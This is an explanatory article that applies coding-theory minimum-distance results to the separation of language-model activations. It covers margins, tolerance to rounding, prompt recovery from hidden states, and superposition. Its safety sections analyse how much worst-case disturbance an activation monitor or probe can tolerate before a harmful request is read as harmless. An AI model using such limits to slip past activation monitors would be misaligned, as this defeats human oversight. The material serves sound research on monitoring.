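# Minimum-distance guarantees from coding theory and the input differences that neural activations can distinguish

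## What does minimum distance guarantee in a code, and what would it mean for activations?

An error-correcting code is a set of strings far enough apart that a receiver can tell which one was sent, even after noise has changed some of the symbols. Mobile phones, compact discs and computer memory all use such codes. The distance between the two closest strings determines exactly how many errors the receiver can correct, whatever those errors are.

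A neural network also turns its inputs into something like strings. For each text or image, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can read directly to check on the network. An auditor might look there for signs that a language model has received a dangerous request. This only works if the activations for dangerous and harmless requests differ by enough that rounding error or some other disturbance cannot make them indistinguishable. Since 1950, coding theory has had a precise account of how much difference is enough, and part of that account also applies to activations.

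### The seven-bit Hamming code

*Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) starts from relay failures in two computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories had built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds. The computers contained 8,900 relays, and two or three failed on a typical day. Self-checking circuits caught the failures, but the machines ran unattended at night and on weekends, so computations often stopped. Hamming wanted the machines to correct the errors and continue.

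One of his codes adds three check bits to a four-bit message. The message goes into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 of a seven-bit string. The sender then sets positions 1, 2 and 4 so that each of three groups of positions contains an even number of ones. Position 1 is set for the group 1, 3, 5 and 7, position 2 for the group 2, 3, 6 and 7, and position 4 for the group 4, 5, 6 and 7. The message 1100 becomes 0111100. The 16 possible messages produce 16 such strings, called *codewords*, which together make up the *codebook*. The other 112 seven-bit strings don't represent any message.

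Suppose noise flips the fifth bit, so that 0111000 arrives. The receiver repeats the three checks. The first and third fail, and the second passes. Writing 1 for each failure and 0 for each pass, from the third check back to the first, gives 101, which is binary for five, the position of the error.

This trick is specific to Hamming's construction, but a decoder can succeed here for a more general reason. The *Hamming distance* between two strings of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. The *minimum distance* of a code, d, is the smallest Hamming distance between any two different codewords. For the seven-bit code, d is 3.

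Checking that by brute force means comparing 120 pairs of codewords, but there is a shortcut because the code is linear. Adding two codewords bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives another codeword, which has a one exactly where the two differ. The distance between them is therefore the number of ones in their sum, called its *weight*. So the minimum distance equals the smallest weight of any codeword other than all zeros, which *Essential Coding Theory* (Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan, 2026) proves for every binary linear code. In Hamming's list, seven codewords have weight 3, seven have weight 4 and one has weight 7, so these fifteen weights are enough to show that the minimum distance is 3. The activations of a network do not generally add up like this, which makes their minimum distance harder to compute.

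### Detection and correction

A code with minimum distance d can detect up to d − 1 errors. That few errors cannot turn one codeword into another, so the receiver can detect them by checking whether the string is in the codebook. With d errors, the string may become a different codeword, and then no check can reveal the errors.

Correcting errors requires a larger minimum distance than detecting the same number of them. Suppose t errors occur and the receiver picks the codeword nearest to the received string. If the sender transmitted c₁ but the receiver picks c₂, the received string is at most t from both codewords. By the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), c₁ and c₂ are then at most 2t apart, which is impossible if 2t is less than the minimum distance d. The receiver can therefore correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, which is one error when d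 = 3.

The seven-bit code can detect two errors or correct one, but a receiver can't do both at once, because one that corrects single errors will choose the wrong codeword after two. Each codeword has seven neighbours at distance one, so the 16 codewords and their neighbours account for all 16 × 8 = 128 seven-bit strings. Two flips therefore always produce a string next to a different codeword. For example, flipping the first two bits of the all-zero codeword gives 1100000, and the nearest codeword to that is 1110000, so the receiver decodes a valid message that nobody sent. A larger d allows more options. Hamming notes that a code with distance 5 can correct two errors, correct one and detect up to three, or detect four and correct none.

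The minimum-distance guarantee requires only a bound on the number of errors and assumes nothing about which bits flip. This is a large part of its appeal to anyone thinking about safety. Guruswami and colleagues call this the adversarial noise model and contrast it with Claude Shannon's model, in which each bit flips at random with a known probability.

### From codewords to states

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer holds one list of numbers per token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) concentrates on the last token's list, because the model predicts the next token from that list alone. This list is the model's *state* at a given layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model with 32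 layers, a state has 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The *representation map* F sends each input to its state at a chosen layer.

With that, most of the coding vocabulary has a counterpart:

| In a code | In a network |
|---|---|
| message | input, such as a prompt |
| encoder | representation map F |
| codeword | state |
| codebook | the states of all inputs in a stated set |
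| Hamming distance | Euclidean (straight-line) distance |
| minimum distance | margin |
| channel noise | disturbance of the state |
| decoder | any procedure that reads information out of a state |

Benedetti and Budinich (2018), in *Neural Relax*, made this translation for a very small network, a layer of 64 neurons. They trained it on seven black-and-white images with a rule that made the seven outputs repel each other like electric charges. Most output values ended up close to +1 or −1, so Hamming distance still made sense, and the smallest distance between any two outputs was about 36. By the rules above, a reader of that layer could detect about 35 wrong values or correct about 17.

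States in a language model are not binary, so the distance between them is Euclidean. Communications engineers routinely work with this distance. Forney's *Lecture 24*, from an MIT course, covers coding directly in Euclidean space and describes strong connections with the binary case. TU Berlin's *Pairwise Error Probability and the Coding-Gain Criterion* describes two signal points separated by a boundary that perpendicularly bisects the line between them. Noise causes one point to be mistaken for the other only if it pushes the received point across this boundary.

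The bigger difference is that an engineer chooses the codewords. *Dense Associative Memories with Analog Circuits* (2025) describes a network whose designers made the 16 Hamming codewords its resting points, with one hidden neuron for each. The network settles back to the right codeword after any single bit flip. A language model's states are produced by training instead, so researchers have to measure how far apart they are.

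### Three ways to measure separation

For a map F and a finite set S of inputs, von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, defines the *margin* as the smallest distance between the states of two different inputs:

m = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖, over all s ≠ s′ in S.

The margin is positive exactly when F is *injective* on S, meaning that no two inputs produce the same state. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this holds almost surely for standard language models, but the margin can still be very small, and its size has to be measured.

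For many safety purposes the margin over all pairs is stricter than necessary. A monitor that has to separate requests a model should refuse from requests it should answer does not need to tell two dangerous requests apart. What counts is the *margin between two sets*, A and B:

m(A, B) = min ‖F(a) − F(b)‖, over all a in A and b in B.

It is at least as large as the margin over all pairs in the combined set, and may be much larger. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses the same definition for classes of images, but measures distance between the images themselves rather than between states.

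The *lower Lipschitz constant* takes account of how different the inputs were, which neither margin does. For prompts of equal length, it is the smallest value, over all pairs, of the distance between the states divided by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. If it equals α, two prompts that differ in k tokens have states at least αk apart. The Hamming code shows that this property is separate from minimum distance. Its minimum distance is 3, but a larger difference between messages need not increase the distance between codewords. The messages 0000 and 1110 differ in three bits, and their codewords also differ in only three, so the encoder's lower Lipschitz constant is just 1.

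### The half-distance rule

Now let something disturb the states, moving each by a distance of at most r. Take two inputs s and s′, and call their disturbed states z and z′. One can travel from F(s) to F(s′) by way of z and z′, and by the triangle inequality that route is at least as long as the straight line:

m ≤ ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ ≤ r + ‖z − z′‖ + r.

So ‖z − z′‖ is at least m − 2r. If r is less than half the margin, this bound is positive and the two inputs remain distinguishable. The correct input can also be recovered from the disturbed state z, which lies within r of F(s) and at least m − r from the state of every other input. Since m − r is larger than r, a search for the nearest undisturbed state returns s.

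Von Strauss proves that the guarantee cannot extend to disturbances of m/2, half the margin. If the two closest states both move to the point midway between them, each travels exactly m/2, and the two inputs then have the same state. Every pair is therefore sure to stay distinct only if each state moves by less than m/2.

The maximum disturbance from rounding is known in advance. If a computer rounds each of the n numbers in a state to the nearest multiple of δ, each number moves by at most δ/2, and the whole state moves by at most √n·δ/2. Von Strauss concludes that rounding cannot merge two inputs if δ is smaller than m/√n, which for 4,096 numbers is one sixty-fourth of the margin m. This condition is sufficient but cautious, since rounding errors seldom all point in the direction that brings two states together.

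The same argument holds for two sets. If the disturbance is smaller than half of m(A, B), the nearest undisturbed state always belongs to the correct set, even if it belongs to the wrong input.

### An example in two dimensions

This example uses invented states of a two-neuron layer on four prompts, each four tokens long. The model should refuse two of the prompts and answer the other two.

| Prompt | Treatment | State |
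|---|---|---|
| How to poison dogs | refuse | (0, 0) |
| How to poison cats | refuse | (1, 0) |
| How to feed dogs | answer | (0, 4) |
| How to feed cats | answer | (4, 3) |

The two poisoning prompts are the closest pair, at distance 1, so the margin is 1 and the half-distance rule covers disturbances below 0.5. They differ in one token, and no other pair has a smaller ratio, so the lower Lipschitz constant is also 1. The closest pair across the two sets is "How to poison dogs" and "How to feed dogs", at distance 4, so the margin between the sets is 4 and the tolerance is 2. These two prompts form a *safety-critical pair* because they differ by one word but call for different treatment, and confusing them could do serious harm.

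If we move the state of "How to poison dogs" 0.8 to the right, to (0.8, 0), the nearest state becomes that of "How to poison cats". A nearest-state decoder then returns the wrong prompt, but a monitor that only chooses between refusing and answering still correctly refuses. If we instead move the state up by 1.9, to (0, 1.9), the monitor still refuses, but only narrowly. There is a tie at (0, 2), and beyond that point the monitor wrongly chooses to answer the poisoning request.

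### Which inputs, which disturbance, which decoder?

The figure of 2 holds only for these four prompts. Adding a harmless fifth prompt with state (0, 1) lowers the tolerance to 0.5. Adding inputs can lower a margin but never raise it, and the set of all prompts up to a model's maximum length, while finite, is far too large to check. For a linear code, the weight rule covers every pair of codewords at once. But an auditor who has measured the margin on a sample of prompts knows it only for that sample, so the first thing to check about any guarantee is which inputs it covers.

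The half-distance rule covers changes to the state after the network has computed it, such as rounding. It doesn't cover rewording the request about dogs, because the new wording is a new input with its own state, and the rule doesn't limit where F puts it. The rule holds even for a disturbance in the worst direction, which is what an attacker with access to the state would choose. Random noise can be much larger than half the margin before it confuses two given states, because in 4,096 dimensions a random disturbance typically has only about a sixty-fourth of its length along the line between them.

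The tolerance achieved also depends on the decoder. In the example, a decoder that picks the nearest listed state achieves the full tolerance of 2. Auditors more often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one property from states. Many probes separate two groups with a straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions. The best straight line between the poisoning and the feeding prompts tolerates disturbances up to about 1.8. A probe that reads only the first of the two numbers cannot separate the two dog prompts, because both have a 0 there, although their states are 4 apart. Yang and colleagues found the same gap between possible and achieved tolerance with real images. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the closest training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while researchers usually test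 classifiers against changes of 0.031. A classifier that stays perfectly accurate on those images under such changes therefore exists, but the trained networks they examined fell well short of it.

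## How far apart does a language model keep different prompts?

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design behind most current language models, almost surely give different prompts different states. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts and found no *collisions*, which are pairs of different prompts with exactly the same state. But their proof doesn't establish how far apart the states are. The smallest distances they measured range from 0.001 to about 9, depending on the model and the layer. A short calculation shows that some long prompts must have almost or exactly the same state.

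### Why exact collisions have probability zero

Take two different prompts, s and s′. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between the two states:

h(θ) = ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖².

The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0, so the proof has to show that this almost never happens.

The function h is *real-analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. This is because a transformer consists of sums, products, exponentials and quotients, and combining real-analytic functions in these ways gives another real-analytic function, as long as nothing divides by zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*, a set that takes up no volume. For example, the polynomial x² − 1 is zero at two points, so a number picked at random from an interval will miss both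 with probability one.

To show that h is not zero everywhere, it's enough to find one choice of parameters that gives the two prompts different states. If the prompts have different lengths or end in different tokens, all the layers can be switched off. The state is then the sum of a vector for the last token and a vector for its position, and these vectors can be chosen so that the two states differ. If the prompts differ only before the last token, a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions) can be set so that the last position receives information almost entirely from the first position where they differ.

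Each pair of prompts therefore collides only on a set of parameters with zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, so the union of their collision sets also has zero volume, and standard random initialisation avoids it with probability one.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training by gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1, has zero probability of moving the parameters into a collision. A step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. It could create collisions with positive probability only by mapping a region that has volume onto a set that has none. The determinant that measures how a step stretches or shrinks volume is also real-analytic, and it is positive when all parameters are zero, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally reversible and cannot collapse volume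 in this way. The same argument works for any finite number of steps.

The theorem requires smooth components, and the 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, all use real-analytic activation functions. Someone could still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same vector. Von Strauss proves a version for each layer separately and extends it to other smooth training methods, such as the optimiser Adam. This version does not cover clipped gradients, hard limits on parameters or low-precision updates. Developers often use these, so the theorem describes an idealised version of how many real models are trained.

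### Why the theorem gives no margin

The theorem doesn't determine whether a positive margin is 1 or 10⁻³⁰. To see why, suppose a toy model has one parameter θ, initialised uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and its states for two prompts are 0 and θ. The states collide only if θ is exactly 0, which has probability zero. But they are less than 0.001 apart with probability 0.001, and more generally less than d apart with probability d, for any d between 0 and 1.

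The large number of possible prompts makes near-collisions harder to rule out. The theorem can cover every prompt up to a maximum length because the chance that any of finitely many probability-zero events occurs is still zero. But if each pair of prompts has even a small positive probability of nearly colliding, those probabilities add up over all the pairs. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, there are about 10⁵¹⁰⁷ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens and 10¹⁰²¹⁴ pairs of them, so a near-collision could be extremely unlikely for any given pair and still occur somewhere.

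### Measured distances

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code. They compared the last-token states of all 5 billion or so pairs and counted anything below 10⁻⁶ as a collision. These were the smallest distances in four of the models:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
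| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The final-layer figures are uncertain because a second table in the same paper, which compares ordinary 32-bit weights with compressed ones, gives different values. It lists 1.274 for Llama instead of 0.620, 1.136 for Mistral instead of 1.274, and 8.780 for Phi-4-mini instead of 9.020. Different prompt samples or numerical precision could explain this. A copying error is also possible, since 1.274 is Mistral's figure in one table and Llama's in the other. Llama's figure is therefore uncertain by about a factor of two, and the smaller value is the more cautious choice.

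The compressed weights gave larger minimum distances, for example 6.597 for Llama at 8 bits and 2.281 at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues write that compression more than doubles the minimum, but at 4 bits it does so only for Phi-4-mini. Compressing the weights produces a different network with different states, so these distances don't show whether the original network's states would stay distinct after rounding.

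In every model in the table, the smallest distance grows with depth. Von Strauss found the same pattern in Llama-3 and Qwen models and attributed most of it to states getting longer in later layers. Divided by the average length of a state, the smallest distance stays roughly level across layers. The raw distance is still the right measure for a disturbance of fixed size, but a disturbance that grows in proportion to the states can confuse two prompts about as easily in late layers as in early ones.

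The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were pieces of Python code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end. This suggests that the minimum distance depends heavily on which near-duplicates a sample contains. A random sample of web text will rarely contain two prompts that differ in one important word, like the requests about poisoning and feeding dogs.

Some of the other tests looked at closely related prompts on purpose:

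- Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model and no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B. That number fits Gemma, whose vocabulary gives 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would give only about 13 billion in total.
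- In a smaller experiment on GPT-2 Small, they added 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. The smallest distance between two continuations of the same prompt, averaged over the prompts, rose from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the last.
- They also put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages in front of the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, which the models complete with "dog". The smallest final-layer distances were 3.494 in Mistral, 6.227 in Llama and 18.913 in Phi-4-mini.

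The last of these is encouraging for anyone who wants to read activations, because the states still differed clearly when the next word was the same. None of the three compares harmful requests with harmless ones.

Von Strauss ran a similar study on Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion. The prompts came from 100,000 film reviews and web texts, cut to equal lengths of between 16 and 512 tokens when the study compared lengths. The study found no collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision. Its reported "margins" are the first percentile of the distances from each prompt to its nearest neighbour, used instead of the minimum to reduce the influence of outliers. One prompt in a hundred therefore has a neighbour closer than the reported margin, and these prompts matter most for a safety guarantee.

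The study also estimates the lower Lipschitz constant, the least distance a state moves per changed token. For each layer, von Strauss sampled 50,000 random pairs of prompts, divided the distance between each pair's states by the number of positions where the prompts differ, and again took the first percentile. The estimates shrink as prompts get longer, especially in the larger models. Von Strauss takes this as a sign that models compress long prompts slightly more.

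Some shrinkage is inevitable, though, if all states stay within a fixed distance R of the origin. No two states can then be more than 2R apart, so two prompts that differ in all K of their tokens have a ratio of at most 2R/K, and the lower Lipschitz constant must fall at least as fast as 1/K. Two random texts also differ in nearly every position, so the estimates mostly reflect the distance between unrelated texts divided by their length. They provide little information about how far a state moves when someone changes a single word.

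### Recovering a prompt from its states

If every prompt has its own state, a decoder can in principle recover the prompt by finding the nearest state in the codebook. For 1,000-token prompts, it would have to search 10⁵¹⁰⁷ candidates. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm, SipIt, avoids this search by using the states at every position instead of only the last one.

The state at position t depends only on the first t tokens, because the model reads from left to right. SipIt starts at the first position and tries tokens from the vocabulary until one produces the observed state, within some tolerance. It keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. In coding terms, it decodes a long message one symbol at a time, using a new codebook at each step with 128,000 codewords, one candidate state for each token in the vocabulary. A 1,000-token prompt requires at most 128 million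 checks.

The half-distance rule determines how much noise SipIt can withstand. Let Δₜ be the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens at position t, given the correct earlier tokens. SipIt recovers the whole prompt if the noise at each position is smaller than Δₜ/2 and the tolerance lies between the noise and Δₜ/2. This can be a much weaker requirement than a large margin over all prompts, because the candidates at each step share the same beginning. But the condition has to hold at every position, because after one wrong token SipIt would compute all later candidates from the wrong text.

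In a test on GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, including some that were random strings of tokens. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying the tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code on 100 ten-token web prompts and also recovered every one.

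Their own variant was less reliable than SipIt. It replaces the unknown token with a vector that can take any value, adjusts the vector until the state matches, and then looks for nearby tokens. With 2,000 candidate tokens per position, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps, it recovered 97.5%. Common words such as "the" and "and" caused many of the failures because their vectors have many close neighbours. Since SipIt succeeds on the same model, the failures come from the search and not from a lack of information in the states.

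Słowikowski and Majewski also found that they could easily detect a failed recovery by feeding the recovered tokens back into the model and comparing the resulting states with the observed ones. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones. An auditor could therefore check a recovered prompt without knowing the original.

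There is less evidence about noise. Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on 4-bit versions of Mistral and Llama, recovered all 50 ten-token prompts, and presented this as support for the noise bound. But if the same 4-bit model produces both the observed states and the candidate states, the correct candidate matches exactly and the test involves no noise. A more direct test would add noise of known size to the observed states and increase it until recovery fails.

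Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, study an even harder case, in which the decoder must infer a model's hidden instructions using only its responses to known questions. They prove that, under mild conditions on the model and with unlimited data, the true instructions fit the responses better than any others, but they are still hard to find. The researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. From 10,000 such responses, their search method recovered instructions that named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, though not the exact wording. The seven standard search methods they tried never found the animal's name.

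### How much rounding can the states survive?

Rounding the 4,096-dimensional states of Llama-3.1-8B is safe if the step between allowed values is smaller than 1/64 of the margin. For the sampled prompts, the smaller of the two final-layer minima is 0.620, so the step must be below about 0.0097. The first-layer minimum is only 0.001, which lowers the limit to about 0.000016.

Von Strauss tested this by rounding the stored states to 8 or 4 bits, which allows 256 or 16 evenly spaced values per number. In each layer, these values span −A to A, where A is the layer's largest absolute value, so the step is 2A/255 at 8 bits and 2A/15 at 4 bits. For a dimension of 4,096, the safety condition then implies that rounding to 8 bits is safe if A is less than about twice the margin, while rounding to 4 bits is safe only if A is less than about an eighth of the margin.

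At 8 bits, none of the models had collisions. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Von Strauss reports that the safety condition holds at 8 bits and fails at 4 bits in the layers where the collisions appear. This agrees with the theory but doesn't quite confirm it, because the check uses first-percentile margins and a strict guarantee would need the true minimum.

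The collisions partly reflect a crude way of rounding. At 4 bits, any number smaller than A/15 becomes zero, and a few very large numbers in a layer can widen the rounding step so much that most of the others become zero. Von Strauss notes this effect of outliers and says that separate ranges for different coordinates could reduce it. The count of 1,713 collisions therefore may not hold for other 4-bit formats.

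### Limits from counting and packing

At any fixed precision, some prompts must collide once prompts are long enough. At 16 bits per number, a state of 4,096 numbers takes up 65,536 bits, so there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. Choosing one of 128,000 tokens takes log₂ 128,000 ≈ 16.97 bits. At 3,863 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so at least two prompts must collide, whatever the model's parameters are. Collisions become certain at 1,932 tokens with 8 bits per number and at 966 tokens with 4 bits. Llama 3.1 accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens, far longer than any of these lengths.

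This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which treats states as exact real numbers. Meaningful prompts may still have distinct states, because almost all possible token sequences are gibberish. If only 16 tokens were plausible at each point in a text, each token would need just 4 bits, and a state stored at 16 bits per number would have room for every plausible prompt of up to 16,384 tokens. The 1,713 collisions have a different cause. Von Strauss used at most 100,000 prompts, and even at 4 bits per number there are 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible states, more than enough to keep those prompts apart.

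A second argument limits the margin even with perfect precision. Suppose N states lie within a distance R of the origin in n dimensions, and their margin is m. Draw a ball of radius m/2 around each state. The balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a larger ball of radius R + m/2. The volume of a ball is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so

N(m/2)ⁿ ≤ (R + m/2)ⁿ, and therefore m ≤ 2R/(N^(1/n) − 1).

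The same kind of argument shows that the seven-bit Hamming code has no room for a seventeenth codeword. With n = 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the formula gives these limits for the set of all prompts of a given length:

| Prompt length in tokens | Largest possible margin |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.9R |
| 512 | 0.60R |
| 1,000 | 0.12R |
| 2,000 | 0.0064R |
| 4,000 | 0.00002R |
| 10,000 | 0.0000000000007R |

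For prompts shorter than about 240 tokens, the formula gives no useful limit, because it allows margins above 2R, the largest distance possible within the ball. At 1,000 tokens, half the largest possible margin is 0.06R, so no model of this width could guarantee that all 1,000-token prompts stay distinct under disturbances larger than that. Trained models probably do worse, since ordinary training does not space the states as evenly as possible.

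Both limits apply to a decoder that reads only the last token's state. SipIt reads one state per token, and once the earlier tokens are known, each state has to distinguish only 128,000 candidates. That takes 17 of the state's 65,536 bits, so neither limit is a problem for SipIt.

The packing limit also applies only to the margin over all pairs of prompts. A network could place all requests it should refuse near one point and all requests it should answer near another, almost 2R away. The margin between the two sets would then be large at any prompt length.

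### Long prompts that differ in one token

Counting and packing arguments show that some long prompts must have nearly identical states, but not which prompts. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) found specific examples. They prove that if two prompts are the same except that the second repeats the last token once more, their final states become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. The proof assumes that the influence of position fades with distance.

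This happens because an attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens so far, with weights that add up to one. In a long run of ones, each token receives only a small share of the weight, so adding another hardly changes the average. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, since a distance can be positive at every length and still shrink towards zero, as 1/n does.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the 1s in a sequence and compared its final states for two sequences that were identical except for an extra 1 at the end of the second. After about 50 digits, the difference between the states was close to the smallest that the number format could represent. With random digits instead of repeated 1s, the states still converged as the sequences grew, but more slowly. When the task was to copy a long string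 of 1s, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

These prompts are far shorter than the 3,863 tokens at which collisions become unavoidable, so Gemma had plenty of room to separate their states, but it used very little of that room for this difference. The same weakness may affect answers. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models, for the last digit of a long sequence of ones ending in a zero, it started to answer "one" once the sequence was about 300 digits long. It did much better when the zero came first. They explain this by counting the routes by which a token can influence the final state. Information from an early token can reach that state through many later positions, whereas information from the last token can pass only through its own.

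Two later studies measured distances between prompts sampled from ordinary text, where two long prompts usually differ almost everywhere. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the minimum distance grows over the first tokens and then levels off. Von Strauss found that margins relative to the size of the states are fairly stable up to 512 tokens. Neither study systematically tested long prompts that differ in a single token, which is where Barbero and colleagues found the convergence. A safety-critical pair could differ this little, for example two copies of a long document in which one word of an instruction has changed. Measuring such pairs, with the changed word at different distances from the end, would show whether the convergence extends beyond strings of digits.

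## How many combinations of features can one layer keep apart?

Someone who checks a model's states for signs of danger usually needs to know only some properties of the prompt, such as whether it mentions a pathogen or asks for instructions. Researchers call these properties *features*. A common hypothesis is that a network gives each feature its own direction in activation space, and that a state is the sum of the directions of the features present. If so, a standard result about error-correcting codes determines which combinations of features can produce the same state.

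Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested whether a vision network's representations add. They summed its representations of an elephant picture and a pink ball picture, and the result was similar to its representation of a picture showing both. Across ten such examples, the match was clearly better than the similarity between the single pictures (p < 10⁻⁵), while adding the raw pixels gave no such match. Ten examples from one image model make the hypothesis plausible, but they are weak evidence about language models.

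### The condition for different states

Let a layer have n dimensions and N features. The feature directions, each of length 1, are the columns of an n × N matrix W. If x is a list of N numbers giving the strength of each feature, with zeros for absent ones, the layer's state is Wx. When N is larger than n, some directions must overlap, which researchers call *superposition*, and many different lists produce the same state. The features can be identified from the state only if some lists are ruled out. Researchers usually assume that x is *k-sparse*, meaning that at most k features are present.

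Two k-sparse lists x and x′ have the same state exactly when W(x − x′) = 0. Their difference has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if two different lists collide, some set of at most 2k columns of W is linearly dependent, meaning that the columns add up to zero when scaled by multipliers that are not all zero. Conversely, if 2k columns are dependent, putting k of the multipliers into x and the other k, with their signs reversed, into x′ gives two lists that collide. So all k-sparse lists have different states exactly when every 2k columns of W are linearly independent. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) writes this condition as spark(W) > 2k, where the *spark* is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns.

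Hamming's code works for the same reason. A *parity-check matrix* describes a linear code. Multiplying a string by this matrix gives the results of the checks, which are all zero only for codewords. For the seven-bit code, the matrix has three rows, one per check, and its columns are the binary numbers from 1 to 7. Because a codeword contributes zero, the results depend only on which bits flipped. When the fifth bit flipped in the earlier example, the checks gave 101, which is the fifth column. The receiver can identify up to k flips if no two sets of up to k flips give the same results, which again requires every 2k columns to be independent. The minimum distance is then above 2k, because the 1s in a codeword of weight w pick out w columns that add up to zero. In the seven-bit code, all columns differ but the first three add up to zero, so the minimum distance is 3 and k is 1.

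Features that are present therefore correspond to flipped bits, and the state corresponds to the check results. The code is the set of lists that W sends to zero. Its minimum distance determines how many features can be present before two combinations share a state.

In n dimensions, any n + 1 columns are dependent, so 2k can be at most n. With 4,096 dimensions, that allows up to 2,048 features to be active at once. Random directions reach this limit with probability one, however many features there are. But the condition is very hard to check for a large W, and like injectivity, it allows different states to be arbitrarily close.

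### Three colours in two dimensions

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates collisions with three colours in a two-dimensional layer. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) both have the state (1/3, 0). This happens because the three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of each colour, here 2/3, never changes the state.

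Any two of the directions are independent, but all three are not, so the general condition holds only for one colour at a time. For two colours, it would require any four directions to be independent, which is impossible in two dimensions. For example, red plus green gives the same state as blue at strength −1.

Red, green and blue cannot have negative strengths. If two different mixtures produce the same state, they differ by an equal amount of all three colours, so one of them must contain all three. Mixtures of at most two colours therefore have different states, even though the general condition does not cover them. With this limit, the layer can no longer represent salmon or white, which contain all three colours.

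If each colour is either on or off, the three single colours and the three pairs form a regular hexagon with sides of length 1, and black, with all colours off, is at its centre. These seven states have a margin of 1, so they tolerate any disturbance below 0.5. White, with all three colours on, is also at the centre, so no monitor or decoder could distinguish it from black.

### How far apart are the combinations?

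To get a margin, the independence condition needs a version with distances. A matrix W has the *restricted isometry property* for 2k-sparse lists, with constant δ between 0 and 1, if every such list v satisfies

(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Wv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖².

Applied to v = x − x′, the left half shows that two states are at least √(1 − δ) times as far apart as their feature lists. The lower Lipschitz constant of the map from features to states is therefore at least √(1 − δ). If every feature is either absent or present with strength 1, two different combinations differ by at least 1, so the margin between their states is at least √(1 − δ). By the half-distance rule, the combination can then still be identified after any disturbance smaller than √(1 − δ)/2.

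Random matrices have this property with high probability once n is at least some constant times k log(N/k). For a given matrix, there is a cruder test that needs only pairs of columns. The inner product of two directions of length 1 is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The *coherence* μ is the largest inner product between two different columns, ignoring signs. Expanding ‖Wv‖² gives ‖v‖² plus cross terms, each containing one such inner product. For a 2k-sparse list, the cross terms can remove at most (2k − 1)μ‖v‖², so

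‖Wv‖² ≥ (1 − (2k − 1)μ)‖v‖².

All k-sparse combinations therefore have different states if (2k − 1)μ is less than 1. For the three colours, μ is 1/2, so the largest k that meets this condition is again 1.

The *Welch bound* limits how small the coherence can be:

μ ≥ √((N − n)/(n(N − 1))).

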